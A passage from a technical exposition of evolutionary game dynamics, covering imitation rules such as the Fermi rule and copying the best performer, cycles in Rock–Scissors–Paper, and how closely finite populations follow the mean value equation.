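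When chance is equally likely to raise or lower the payoff difference by a given amount, its main effect is much like that of a higher K. The errors cancel when the average payoffs are equal, so the rest point stays where it is and the population moves more slowly near it. A higher K alone cannot move the Hawk–Dove rest point away from 0.25. The rest point shifts because the payoff distribution is skewed, since at that mixture a Hawk earns slightly more than a Dove three times out of four and much less the rest of the time. For large K, the rest point is at about 0.25 + 0.24/K², where the second term comes from the average cube of the payoff difference.

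In this example, the effect fades quickly as players average over more games. When each player averages over just two games, the rest point falls from 0.38 to 0.28 with K = 1, and from 0.50 to 0.29 without noise. Averaging over a few games is therefore enough here to make it reasonable to assume that players compare expected payoffs, although games with rare but very large gains or losses would require longer averages.

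### When the players being compared have also played each other

All these results assume that the two players faced different opponents. Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, show that otherwise even a linear rule can lead to a different outcome. Suppose each player averages over k games, one of them against the player she is about to compare herself with. For a Hawk and a Dove, that game always gives the Hawk 6 and the Dove 4. Applied to this example, their formula puts the rest point at

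x = 0.25 + 0.5/(k − 1).

The equilibrium share of Hawks is 0.30 when each player plays 11 games, 0.50 with three games and 0.75 with two. If the players' only game is the one against each other, Hawks take over completely. The Fermi rule gives the same result in that case for any noise level K, because the Hawk always has the higher payoff.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, found similarly large effects under the Moran process. In a population of 100, they let a fixed number of randomly chosen pairs play between one birth and the next. One of their games was Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, with cooperators in place of Doves. The usual theory predicts 19 per cent cooperators in this game. When 100 pairs played between births, the population stayed near that share for a long time. With ten pairs it stayed at a lower share, and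 with five there was no lasting mixture and cooperators tended to disappear.

In the extreme case of one game per birth, only the two players who have just met have any payoff, so one of them must be the parent. Pairs with the same strategy have no net effect, so the outcome depends on how the two strategies do against each other. In the running example, the share of Hawks would grow at x(1 − x)·(6 − 4)/(6 + 4) until no Doves were left. Even a dominant strategy can lose this way, as strategy 1 did from most starting points in a game where it earns 1 against itself and 0.25 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 0.75 against strategy 1 and 0.01 against itself.

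When individuals play so few games, most of the population has no fitness, so the population is effectively tiny. Roca and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the result by giving everyone some fitness that did not depend on the game. In a coordination game, the tipping point still shifted noticeably when this background contributed about as much as the game itself, though by less than before. They expect the effect of playing few games to matter most in social learning, where people may change their behaviour after only a few interactions.

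## What happens when players copy the best performer?

Without noise, the Fermi rule becomes "imitate if better", where a player compares herself with one other player. Under "imitate the best", she looks at several players, or all of them, and copies whoever earned the most. In a two-strategy game with average payoffs, imitating the best only makes the population move faster. With three strategies, with payoffs from single games, or with only a few players, it can change where the population ends up.

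In the three versions of this rule, a player copies the best of k players sampled at random, the best in the whole population, or the best in a fixed neighbourhood, such as the adjacent sites on a lattice. The neighbourhood version requires a structured population, while the other two work in a well-mixed one.

### The best of a few observed players

Suppose a player with a chance to revise sees k random others and copies the highest earner among them if that person earns more than she does. Players compare average payoffs, and Hawks are ahead. Hawks then never switch. A Dove becomes a Hawk if at least one of the k players is a Hawk, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. Therefore

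dx/dt = (1 − x)[1 − (1 − x)^k].

When Doves are ahead, the same reasoning gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x^k). With k = 1, this is "imitate if better".

| Players observed, k | Rise in Hawks' share at x = 0.1 | Time from 10 to 25 per cent Hawks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The rest point stays at 25 per cent. Observing more people helps a better strategy most when it is rare. While Hawks are very few, their share grows about k times as fast as under "imitate if better".

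With more strategies, k can also affect the direction. The reviser and the people she observes are k + 1 random players, and she ends up with the strategy of the highest earner among them. Let F_i be the share of players who earn no more than u_i. If all strategies have different payoffs, then

dx_i/dt = F_i^(k+1) − (F_i − x_i)^(k+1) − x_i.

In the earlier example, three strategies earn 1, 2 and 4 and have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If each player observes k others, the share of the middle strategy changes at the rate 0.7^(k+1) − 0.4^(k+1) − 0.3. It grows for k = 1 (+0.03) but shrinks for k = 2 (−0.021), because a second observation makes players more likely to see someone using the best strategy.

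### Copying a lucky player

When players compare single games, the highest earner in a sample may just have been lucky. In the Hawk–Dove game, a Hawk that has just met a Dove earned 6, the highest possible payoff. A reviser therefore ends up as a Hawk if anyone among the k + 1 players earned 6, or if all of them are Hawks that met other Hawks. If they all faced different opponents, the population is at rest when

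x = 1 − [1 − x(1 − x)]^(k+1) + x^(2(k+1)).

The population settles at 50 per cent Hawks for k = 1 and about 71 per cent for k = 4, and this share approaches 100 per cent as k grows. Larger samples therefore move the population further from the Nash equilibrium of 25 per cent Hawks.

Schlag shows that imitate the best also fails his test for bandits, which requires that a rule never lower the expected payoff. So does "imitate the best average", in which a player first averages the payoffs she sees for each action. Suppose a safe action always pays 2, and a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3, for an average of 2.5. If each player observes two others, both rules move the population towards the safe action from every mixture.

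Large samples cause the opposite mistake. If the risky action pays 6 with probability only 0.1, its average payoff is 1.5, so the safe action is better. But if players copy the best of 50 others, the risky action takes over, because once it is common, a sample that large nearly always includes someone who got 6.

### From the Moran process to imitate the best

Another way to reach the rule is to increase the weight players give to payoffs. Szabó and Fáth describe a family of rules that Martin Nowak and colleagues used in 1994 for players with fixed neighbours. In a well-mixed population, a player copies strategy j with a probability proportional to its share times its payoff to the power q:

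w(i→j) = x_j·u_j^q / Σ_l x_l·u_l^q.

The mean value equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i·u_i^q / (Σ_l x_l·u_l^q) − x_i.

With q = 1, the rule is the Moran process at full selection intensity. As q grows, the term with the highest payoff dominates the sum, and the rule approaches "imitate the best". When 10 per cent of players are Hawks, their share rises at a rate of 0.011 for q = 1, 0.16 for q = 10, 0.87 for q = 50 and 0.9 in the limit.

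Like the Moran process, this family requires positive payoffs and depends on their ratios. Adding 10 to every payoff means q must be about three times as large to have the same effect at this mixture.

Increasing either q or the sample size k leads to the rule of copying the best in the whole population. But as the population passes the rest point, the speed changes smoothly for any finite q, while under the sampling rule it jumps for every k.

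### The best in the whole population

If everyone copies the highest earner in the population, the share of the best strategy, x_i, grows at rate 1 − x_i. Every other share, x_j, shrinks at rate x_j, so the second-best strategy loses the same proportion of its users per unit time as the worst one. The population moves in a straight line towards the state where everyone uses the best strategy, until a different strategy becomes the best.

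The same equation describes best response, an innovative rule in which a player switches to the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the current population. As long as every strategy has some users, the highest earner is using that strategy. However, an imitator has to see what everyone earns but need not know the game, while a best responder needs to know the payoff table and the current shares.

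Once a strategy has died out, the rules can lead to different outcomes, because only best response can introduce a strategy that nobody is playing. If Rock is missing from Rock-Paper-Scissors, imitators all end up playing Scissors, while best responders bring Rock back.

The rules can also differ if players have different payoffs. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) divides the population into types that earn different payoffs from the same two strategies. The top earner may belong to a type that does well with a strategy, and others copy that strategy even if it is worse for them.

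*Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics* (2024) notes that best response leads to Nash equilibria in several broad classes of games, including potential games. Best response may not lead to an equilibrium in cyclic games.

### A cycle that the replicator equation does not have

Szabó and Fáth compare three equations in a Rock–Scissors–Paper game with payoffs of 0.55 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. All three equations have a rest point where one third of the population plays each strategy and every player's average payoff is −0.15.

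Under the replicator equation, this rest point is repelling. To see why, consider the product P of the three shares, which is largest at the rest point and zero when any strategy is missing. The growth rate of each share is its payoff minus the average, so the growth rate of P is the sum of these:

(1/P)·dP/dt = u_R + u_S + u_P − 3ū = −0.45·[1 − 3(x_R·x_S + x_S·x_P + x_P·x_R)].

The bracket is zero when each strategy makes up one third of the population and positive otherwise, so P keeps falling. The population spirals outward, and each strategy in turn makes up nearly all of it.

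Best response also drives the population away from the rest point, but only as far as a stable cycle. Let M be the payoff of the current best strategy, say Paper. As players switch to Paper, the share playing other strategies shrinks by the factor e^(−t), and Paper earns 0 against itself, so M shrinks by the same factor. When Scissors becomes the best strategy, its payoff equals Paper's, so M continues towards zero without a jump. M is −0.15 at the rest point and 0.55 when everyone plays the same strategy. The states where M = 0 form a triangle between these extremes, and the population approaches it from both sides.

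This is the Shapley triangle, named after an example Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. At each corner, the three strategies have shares of 54, 30 and 16 per cent, and a full cycle takes about 1.8 units of time. No strategy's share falls below 16 per cent, so a large population that copies its best performer follows the same cycle. In this game, copying the best therefore preserves all three strategies much better than proportional imitation does.

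*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes convergence to Shapley's cycle as surprisingly robust, and includes the replicator equation among the dynamics that show it. This is compatible with the outward spiral because the average of the shares over time approaches the triangle, even though the shares themselves spiral outward. The population spends most of its time with nearly everyone using one strategy, and that strategy is the best response to the average so far. The average therefore moves as it would under best response, but more and more slowly.

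The third equation comes from logit choice, with K again the noise:

dx_i/dt = exp(u_i/K) / Σ_j exp(u_j/K) − x_i.

As K approaches zero, this rule becomes best response. Szabó and Fáth report that the rest point is unstable for K below about 0.07, where a cycle develops, and stable for larger K. Near the rest point, payoff differences enlarge a small deviation at rate 0.45/(6K), while the term −x_i shrinks it at rate 1. These rates are equal at K = 0.075. With more noise (larger K), players respond too weakly to payoff differences to sustain the cycle.

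Noise in the Fermi rule cannot stabilise the rest point in this way, because it only slows the replicator equation there.

### Observing two players in a cyclic game

Players in a cyclic game can stay close to equilibrium by imitating others, without knowing the game or seeing the whole population. In *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games*, Hofbauer and Schlag (2000) study two large populations that play a game like matching pennies in rounds. Between rounds, some players observe the results of a few others in their own population. The equilibrium is unstable because the shares of players using each strategy change in steps, but if each observer sees the results of at least two others, there is an imitation rule under which play ends up cycling closely around the equilibrium. In an earlier discussion paper, Hofbauer and Schlag state that when few players receive information in each round,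 long-run play is close to equilibrium if and only if the sample size exceeds one.

Their rule is not imitate the best. As Ania (2000) explains in *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, a player considers the people she has observed one after another, copying each with a probability proportional to that person's payoff, whatever she earned herself. Rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let p_i be the average payoff of strategy i and p̄ the population average. If every player observes one other, x_i changes by x_i(p_i − p̄) per round, which is the replicator equation in discrete time. If every player observes two, the change is

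x_i(p_i − p̄)(2 − p̄).

The extra factor is larger when the average payoff is lower, so the population that is doing worse moves relatively faster. The same imbalance makes the Moran process spiral inward in the Battle of the Sexes. As the number of observed players grows, the factor approaches 1/p̄, which gives a discrete version of the adjusted replicator equation. The discrete steps counter the inward push with an outward one, but the outward push is small if few players revise in each round.

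In matching pennies, copying the better of two observed players also makes the population spiral in towards an even split, if players compare average payoffs and revise one at a time. Suppose 80 per cent of males are faithful. Their share falls at a rate of 0.288 when philandering has the higher payoff, but rises at a rate of only 0.192 when being faithful does, so the population moves towards an even split faster than away from it. If players observe only one person, both rates are 0.16 and the population cycles in closed loops.

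### Copying the most profitable competitor

In a small group, copying the best performer can differ from best response even when every strategy is in use. The classic result, from Vega-Redondo's *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), concerns a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which a few firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms that copy whichever firm made the most profit, and occasionally try something else, end up at the competitive (or Walrasian) output, where the price equals the cost of producing another unit.

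Suppose two firms can each produce a unit at a cost of 1, and the price is 13 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units, sells them at a price of 5 and makes a profit of 16. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to 4. That firm now makes 15 and its competitor 12. Its profit has fallen by 1, but it makes more than its competitor, so the competitor copies it. The same happens when one of them tries 6. Once both produce 6, the price equals the cost and neither makes any profit. A firm that then tries 7 loses 7 while its competitor loses 6, and one that goes back to 5 makes 5 while its competitor makes 6. In both cases, the firm that changed its output does worse than its competitor, so the competitor doesn't copy it.

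The outcome depends on firms copying their own competitors, whose profits they also affect. If they looked only at firms in other, similar markets, the firm that raised its output to 5 would make 15 while firms in markets where nobody changed output still made 16, so nobody would copy it. In a large population, one player has almost no effect on anyone else's payoff, so copying the best performer coincides with best response. With many firms, the Nash equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

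*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to a wider class of games, including some in which people share a common resource. But *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that with even the slightest difference in firms' costs, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run, so the theory no longer singles out the competitive outcome. The paper also reports that the competitive outcome nevertheless predicted behaviour in laboratory markets well.

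Schlag's argument for proportional imitation doesn't carry over to such markets either. Ania considers games in which everyone's payoff depends on what everyone else does, and lets players observe the whole population. The only rules that never lower expected payoffs in these games are trivial ones, such as never switching or switching only after the lowest possible payoff. For any other rule, there is a game in which the action a player switches to is the worst one available.

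### Why the usual approximation theorems do not apply

The standard theorems that justify the mean value equation for large populations assume that its right-hand side is Lipschitz continuous. This means that the rates of change at any two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. The distance between two solutions then grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) over a time t, which also limits how far small random deviations can carry the population from its predicted path.

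No such L exists for a rule with a jump. An example is the coordination game with its tipping point at two thirds, when everyone copies the best performer. After one unit of time, a population that starts just below the tipping point has a share of about 0.25, while one that starts just above it has a share of about 0.88, however small the initial difference.

Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, replace the equation with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible speeds at each state instead of a single speed. Where the equation jumps, the set includes the speeds on both sides and everything between them. For Hawks and Doves who copy the best performer, the set at 25 per cent Hawks is the interval from −0.25 to 0.75. The interval contains zero, so the population can rest at that state, even though the speed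 is never close to zero on either side. In a finite population, the share of Hawks hovers around this threshold, spending about a quarter of the time below it, where it rises quickly, and three quarters above it, where it falls slowly.

Roth and Sandholm prove that over any finite period, a large enough population very probably stays close to some solution of the inclusion. For the long run, they show that the population's stationary distribution concentrates on the Birkhoff centre. A state belongs to this set if some solution starting from it repeatedly comes back arbitrarily close to it, or if it is a limit of such states.

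These results are weaker than the usual ones because an inclusion can have many solutions from the same starting point, as "imitate if better" does at a tipping point, and the population cannot follow all of these solutions. Roth and Sandholm show that for best response, the details of the rule determine which ones it can follow. The population stays at the tipping point if indifferent players keep their strategy, but leaves at once if they sometimes switch. With 100 players and a tipping point at two thirds, the population can never be exactly at the tipping point, because two thirds of 100 is not a whole number.

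A similar problem occurs when a strategy is missing. With very few Hawks, the share of Hawks rises at a rate close to 1, but with none it doesn't rise at all. The inclusion must therefore allow every rate from 0 to 1 in a population of only Doves. As a result, it has solutions in which Hawks appear in a population that had none, which can't happen when players only imitate each other.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi apply this method to a population that copies its highest earners. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) had already applied it to best response, and *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) to mixed groups. When people differ in their payoffs, a finite population that copies its highest earners can fluctuate forever. In simulations with six types of people and between 40 and 320 players, these fluctuations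 became smaller as the population grew. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that for two strategies, under mild conditions on the payoffs, the fluctuations, measured as shares of the population, shrink to zero as the population size goes to infinity.

They leave open whether this also holds for more than two strategies. The Rock–Scissors–Paper game suggests that it does not hold in general, because the size of the Shapley triangle does not depend on the number of players. A population that copies its best performer keeps cycling around the triangle for any fixed period, provided the population is large enough.

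## How closely does a finite population follow the equation?

The mean value equation predicts a single smooth path, but a population of N players moves in random steps of size 1/N. Over a fixed period, a large population very probably stays close to the predicted path, at a typical distance proportional to 1/√N. Given unlimited time, it may end up far from that path. The size of the random deviations also depends on the update rule, even among rules with the same mean value equation.

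### A bound for a fixed period

As *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) explains, a short interval in a large population contains many revisions, during which the switching probabilities hardly change. The law of large numbers then keeps the population close to its expected motion. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, turned this idea into a bound. Let D be the largest gap between any strategy's actual and predicted share at any moment from 0 to T. If N is large enough,

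Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2m·exp(−ε²cN).

Here ε is the deviation we are willing to tolerate, and m is the number of shares that can vary independently, which is 1 for a single population with two strategies. The constant c is positive and does not depend on N or ε. The proof gives it as

c = exp(−2LT)/(8ΓT),

where Γ depends on the size of a single step and on the maximum speed of the equation. (The last line of the published proof has a slightly different formula, but this one follows from the inequality above it.) L is again the Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the speed varies from state to state.

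The proof treats each revision as an expected move plus a random error that averages zero. Over a time T there are NT such errors of size about 1/N, so their sum is typically about √(T/N), and the chance that it exceeds η is at most about exp(−η²N/(2ΓT)). But an early error also changes the population's later speed, which can enlarge the error by a factor of up to exp(LT). The population can therefore end up ε away from the path only if the errors sum to at least (ε/2)·exp(−LT). Substituting this for η gives the bound.

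The bound is very conservative. In the Hawk–Dove example under the Fermi rule with K = 1, where L is about 0.9, it requires about 270,000 players to guarantee a 99 per cent chance of staying within 0.05 of the path for one unit of time. For ten units, it requires about 30 trillion, because it allows for errors that grow exponentially the whole time, whereas in this game the errors shrink near the rest point.

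The bound does not cover rules whose speed is discontinuous, because they have no such L. For the Fermi rule, L grows like 1/K as the noise K falls. This weakens the bound, even though the population follows the equation more closely near the rest point.

Thomas Kurtz had already proved in 1970, for a much wider class of processes, that the chance of a given deviation from the equation goes to zero as N grows, and Sandholm applied his theorem to games in 2003. The theorem doesn't give a figure for that chance at any particular N. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) gives an explicit bound, with a proof that needs only undergraduate probability. It aims to make Benaïm and Weibull's result easier to follow rather than to improve on it, since the original leaves the reader to fill in part of the derivation for the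 case where players revise at random times.

When several players can revise in the same time step, the population follows the equation closely only if N is large and each player's chance of revising in a step is small (*Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*).

### How long a population stays near a stable state

For long periods, Benaïm and Weibull restart the clock after every unit of time. Suppose the population is near an attractor, such as a stable rest point or a stable cycle. Within one unit the equation carries it some way back towards the attractor, so to escape it must deviate by at least some fixed ε during a single unit. The chance of this is at most 2m·exp(−αN), where α = ε²c and c is now the constant for T = 1. The expected time before the population leaves is therefore at least

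exp(αN)/(4m) − 1.

The errors no longer build up over the whole period, because the attractor keeps removing them. *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* (2018) proves a related result for potential games: imitators approach the evolutionarily stable states of the game restricted to the strategies present at the start, and remain close to them for a long time.

A population leaves an unstable rest point much sooner. Under the equation, a population that starts exactly at the tipping point between two competing conventions stays there forever. In a finite population, chance pushes it off by about 1/√N, and the deviation then grows exponentially at a rate r, so the time to leave grows only as (ln N)/(2r). For example, if matching gives a payoff of 1 on one strategy and 2 on the other, r is 1/3 under the Fermi rule with K = 1, and having a hundred times as many players adds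 only about seven units of time.

### Why the order of the limits matters

In a population of Hawks and Doves who copy each other under the Fermi rule, starting at 25 per cent Hawks, the share stays at 25 per cent over any fixed period with a probability that approaches 1 as N goes to infinity. If N is fixed, one of the strategies eventually disappears with probability 1, because a long enough run of chance switches is certain to happen and imitators cannot bring back a lost strategy. Benaïm and Weibull prove this for any imitative rule under which, while more than one strategy is in use, players of each one sometimes abandon it. A state that lasts very long but not forever is called metastable.

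The two limits give different answers because the waiting time depends on N. With K = 1, Hawks last on average about a thousand units of time in a population of 50, several hundred thousand in a population of 100 and tens of billions in a population of 200. An experiment or simulation could easily show the second limit with 20 players but would never show it with 200.

If players also occasionally pick a strategy at random, nothing disappears for good, and we can ask where a large population spends most of its time in the long run. The mean value equation cannot answer this when it has two stable rest points. In the long-run distribution with two strategies, the population must move up from any configuration to the next as often as it moves back down. The relative probability of the two ends is therefore a product of ratios T⁺/T⁻, and is roughly

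exp(N·∫ ln(T⁺/T⁻) dx),

with the integral running from x = 0 to x = 1. It depends on the ratio of T⁺ to T⁻, whereas the mean value equation depends on their difference.

An earlier working paper with the same title, *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2000), applies this to a coordination game that Binmore and Samuelson studied. An A player earns 1 against A and 0 against B. A B player earns, say, 0.6 against A and 0.5 against B. Everyone is better off if all play A, but A's share grows only when it is above about 56 per cent. The players use the own-dissatisfaction rule with random aspiration levels.

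The integral is about +0.2, so a large population spends almost all its time near A, even though more starting points lead to B. A is harder to leave because an A-player earns 1 when nearly everyone plays A and is hardly ever dissatisfied, whereas a B-player earns 0.5 when nearly everyone plays B, is dissatisfied half the time, and so often copies one of the few A-players.

Under the Fermi rule, ln(T⁺/T⁻) is simply the payoff difference divided by K. The integral is then −0.05/K, and the population spends most of its time near B. The two rules have the same tipping point and move the shares in the same direction everywhere, yet they favour different conventions in the long run. They disagree whenever B's payoff against A lies between 0.5 and 0.75. (The working paper's formal proposition reverses the outcomes on either side of 0.75, but its discussion agrees with the calculation here.)

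### Adding noise to the equation

To describe the fluctuations themselves, Traulsen and colleagues keep one more term when they expand the two-strategy master equation. Let ρ(x, t) be the probability density of the share x. With one revision every 1/N units of time, the master equation is

ρ(x, t + 1/N) − ρ(x, t) = ρ(x − 1/N, t)·T⁺(x − 1/N) + ρ(x + 1/N, t)·T⁻(x + 1/N) − ρ(x, t)·[T⁺(x) + T⁻(x)].

For large N, each function at a neighbouring state can be replaced by the first terms of its Taylor series, g(x ± 1/N) ≈ g(x) ± g′(x)/N + g″(x)/(2N²). The terms without derivatives cancel. The first derivatives leave the difference T⁺ − T⁻, and the second derivatives leave the sum T⁺ + T⁻. Multiplying by N gives the Fokker–Planck equation:

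∂ρ/∂t = −∂/∂x[a(x)·ρ] + ½·∂²/∂x²[b²(x)·ρ],

with a = T⁺ − T⁻ and b² = (T⁺ + T⁻)/N.

The first term moves the distribution along the path of the mean value equation, and the second spreads it out. The Langevin equation describes the same process for a single population:

dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)·ξ(t),

where ξ is white noise, a random push that is independent from moment to moment. Over a short time dt, the share changes by a·dt plus a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and variance b²·dt.

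At 10 per cent Hawks with the Fermi rule and K = 1, T⁺ is 0.058 and T⁻ is 0.032, so the drift is 0.026 per unit of time. With 100 players, the noise over one unit of time has a standard deviation of about 0.03, roughly as large as the drift. With 10,000 players, the standard deviation is 0.003.

Traulsen and colleagues tested the expansion on the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. With 200 players, simulations of the Moran process followed the adjusted replicator equation, and those of linear pairwise comparison followed the standard one. They then varied N and, averaging over a million runs, compared the simulations with each equation at the time it predicts 50 per cent defectors. The error in the average share of defectors and the variance between runs both shrank as 1/N. The Langevin equation reproduced both very closely.

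Because the variance is proportional to 1/N, a single population typically deviates from the equation by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so halving the deviation requires four times as many players. The average over many populations follows the equation more closely because deviations in opposite directions mostly cancel. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the equation and is proportional to the variance.

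With more than two strategies, the noise in different strategies' shares is correlated, because one strategy's gain is another's loss. *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* derives the corresponding equations and tests them in a Rock-Paper-Scissors game. The time needed to simulate every individual grows like N², while the time needed to solve the Langevin equation doesn't depend on N. For one set of results with 10,000 players, the simulations took 1,418 hours and solving the equation took 49 minutes.

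The approximation is less reliable where a strategy is nearly extinct, because it treats shares as continuous when the smallest nonzero share is 1/N. Without mutation, it still agreed well with the simulations, even in small populations. With mutation, the agreement was excellent when the mutation rate was above 1/N but worse below it. With 100 players and one mutation in every thousand revisions, for example, a lost strategy takes about ten units of time to reappear, whereas in the continuous equation it starts to return at once.

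The Fokker–Planck equation is also inaccurate for very rare events. Under the Fermi rule with K = 1, the master equation gives a waiting time for the loss of Hawks that grows like exp(0.125·N), while the Fokker–Planck equation gives exp(0.120·N). The difference is small for 50 players, but for 1,000 the Fokker–Planck waiting time is more than a hundred times too short.

### The same equation with different noise

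The drift depends on the difference between T⁺ and T⁻, and the noise depends on their sum, so rules with the same mean value equation can differ in noise. When Hawks and Doves earn the same, a player using linear pairwise comparison copies the player she meets with probability one half, so T⁺ + T⁻ is x(1 − x). In the same situation, nobody switches under proportional imitation with average payoffs, so the sum is zero.

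To see how much this matters, we can calculate how far the population strays from a stable rest point x*. Close to it, the drift is approximately −r(x − x*) for some rate r. The variance σ² then changes according to

dσ²/dt = −2rσ² + (T⁺ + T⁻)/N,

because the drift shrinks existing deviations while the noise creates new ones. They balance when

σ² = (T⁺ + T⁻)/(2rN).

The rules below all have the mean value equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 4x)/5 in the Hawk–Dove game. At the rest point of 25 per cent Hawks, r is 0.15.

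| Rule | T⁺ + T⁻ at the rest point | Standard deviation of Hawks' share, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, average payoffs | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional imitation, single games | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Own dissatisfaction only | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| Linear pairwise comparison | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| Other person's success only | 0.281 | 0.097 |

Under proportional imitation with average payoffs, every switch moves the population towards the rest point, and nothing changes once exactly 25 of the 100 players are Hawks. *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (2010) calls this outcome internal absorption. Hawks never die out because they never switch while they earn more, so the earlier result that imitators eventually all use one strategy does not apply. If players instead compare payoffs from single games, the mean value equation stays the same, but the randomness of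 those payoffs reintroduces noise.

For some rules, the noise does not depend on the payoffs. If the probability that one player copies another and the probability of the reverse always add up to 1, then T⁺ + T⁻ = x(1 − x) in every two-strategy game. This holds for linear pairwise comparison and the Fermi rule, but not for the Moran process, where every death leads to copying and T⁺ + T⁻ = 2x(1 − x) at equal payoffs. In the Hawk–Dove example with s = 1, the Moran process has a variance of ū/(4N) around the rest point, which gives a standard deviation of 0.11 for 100 players. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the variance, because it weakens selection without reducing the noise.

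### The Fermi rule near its rest point

For the Fermi rule, the result is particularly simple. Near 25 per cent Hawks, the payoff difference 1 − 4x is small compared with K, so tanh((1 − 4x)/2K) is approximately −2(x − ¼)/K. The drift therefore pulls the population back at the rate r = 2x(1 − x)/K. The noise is x(1 − x)/N, and the factor x(1 − x) cancels:

σ² = [x(1 − x)/N] / [4x(1 − x)/K] = K/(4N).

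With 100 players and K = 1, the variance is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the share of Hawks is between 15 and 35 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. The 4 in the formula is the slope of the payoff difference, so fluctuations are smaller in a game whose payoffs change more steeply with the shares.

This also shows that the general bound is conservative. A population that starts at the rest point needs roughly 1,500 players to stay within 0.05 of it for ten units of time with 99 per cent probability, rather than the 30 trillion given by the general bound.

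The formula works only for moderate K. With K = 10 and 100 players, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16, so the population often comes close to losing its Hawks and the linear approximation no longer holds. The formula also fails as K approaches zero, because even a small deviation then produces a payoff difference that is large compared with K. In this limit the rule becomes "imitate if better", and every switch made when payoffs are unequal moves the population towards the rest point. The population therefore stays within a step or two of that point, and the deviations are proportional to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

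### When the fluctuations are too large

Helbing's upper limit on the relative variance is about 0.04 for the simple equation and 0.12 for the corrected one. Under the Fermi rule, the relative variance for Hawks at the rest point is 4K/N. With K = 1, the simple equation therefore needs at least 100 players and the corrected one at least 34.

His model of pedestrians choosing a side has only 40 of them. Its fluctuations grow as the rate of spontaneous switching, W, falls towards its critical value, which is 0.25 when choosing the same side earns an extra payoff of 1. At an even split both sides earn the same, so under proportional imitation only spontaneous switching creates noise, and the formula above gives

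σ² = W/[N(4W − 1)].

The standard deviation is 0.11 for W = 0.5 and 0.19 for W = 0.3. At W = 0.25 the formula gives infinity, because the pull towards an even split has disappeared.

Below the critical value, the distribution has two peaks. When the peaks are at 10 and 90 per cent and equally likely, the relative variance is 0.64, far above both thresholds. The equation can still describe a single population near one of the peaks. Benaïm and Weibull's result implies that the time the population stays there grows exponentially with N, so the equation remains useful much longer for 400 pedestrians than for 40.

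Helbing also noticed a "strange cusp" in the distribution at an even split. It comes from the kink in proportional imitation at the point where players stop copying one side and start copying the other. The cusp disappeared when he replaced the rule with a smooth one, in which the copying rate is an exponential function of the payoff difference.

### Noise that produces cycles

With two strategies, noise only moves the share up and down around a stable rest point, but with three it can produce regular-looking cycles that the equation does not predict. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) studies this in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds. Players always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat players receive a slightly lower payoff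 because they have to remember that move, and players occasionally mutate to another strategy.

For a suitable mutation rate, the deterministic equation has a stable rest point with all three strategies present, and the population spirals into it. In a finite population, random fluctuations keep pushing the strategies' shares away from this point. Each push starts a new spiral with the same period, so the cycling continues instead of fading.

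Bladon and colleagues write each share as x_i + ξ_i/√N, the deterministic value plus a fluctuation, and expand the master equation in powers of 1/√N. The largest terms give the mean value equation. The next ones give a linear Langevin equation for the fluctuations,

dξ/dt = Jξ + η,

where the matrix J describes how the deterministic equation responds to small deviations and η is white noise. From this they calculate the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the shares oscillate at each frequency. For the Moran process with 12,000 players and a low mutation rate, the calculated spectrum agreed almost perfectly with simulations. It had a clear peak at an angular frequency of about 0.05, or a period of about 125 units of time.

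The cycles shrink only as 1/√N. With some parameters, they are still as large as the shares in a population of around 10,000. Someone observing such a population for much less than a full period might conclude that cooperation, or defection, had taken over.

They compared four update rules: the Moran process, a linear version of it, linear pairwise comparison and the Fermi rule. All four produced cycles. The spectra of the two Moran processes were almost indistinguishable. The Fermi rule gave the fastest cycles. At the same mutation rate, its rest point was also the closest to becoming unstable, which makes a large peak more likely.

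The choice of K probably explains much of this. Payoffs are totals over ten rounds, and one strategy can earn about 20 more than another, while K is 1. With these values, the Fermi rule responds about ten times as strongly to small payoff differences as linear pairwise comparison does. A larger K would slow the cycles, so the comparison doesn't show that the Fermi rule always produces faster ones.

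### Players who act on old information

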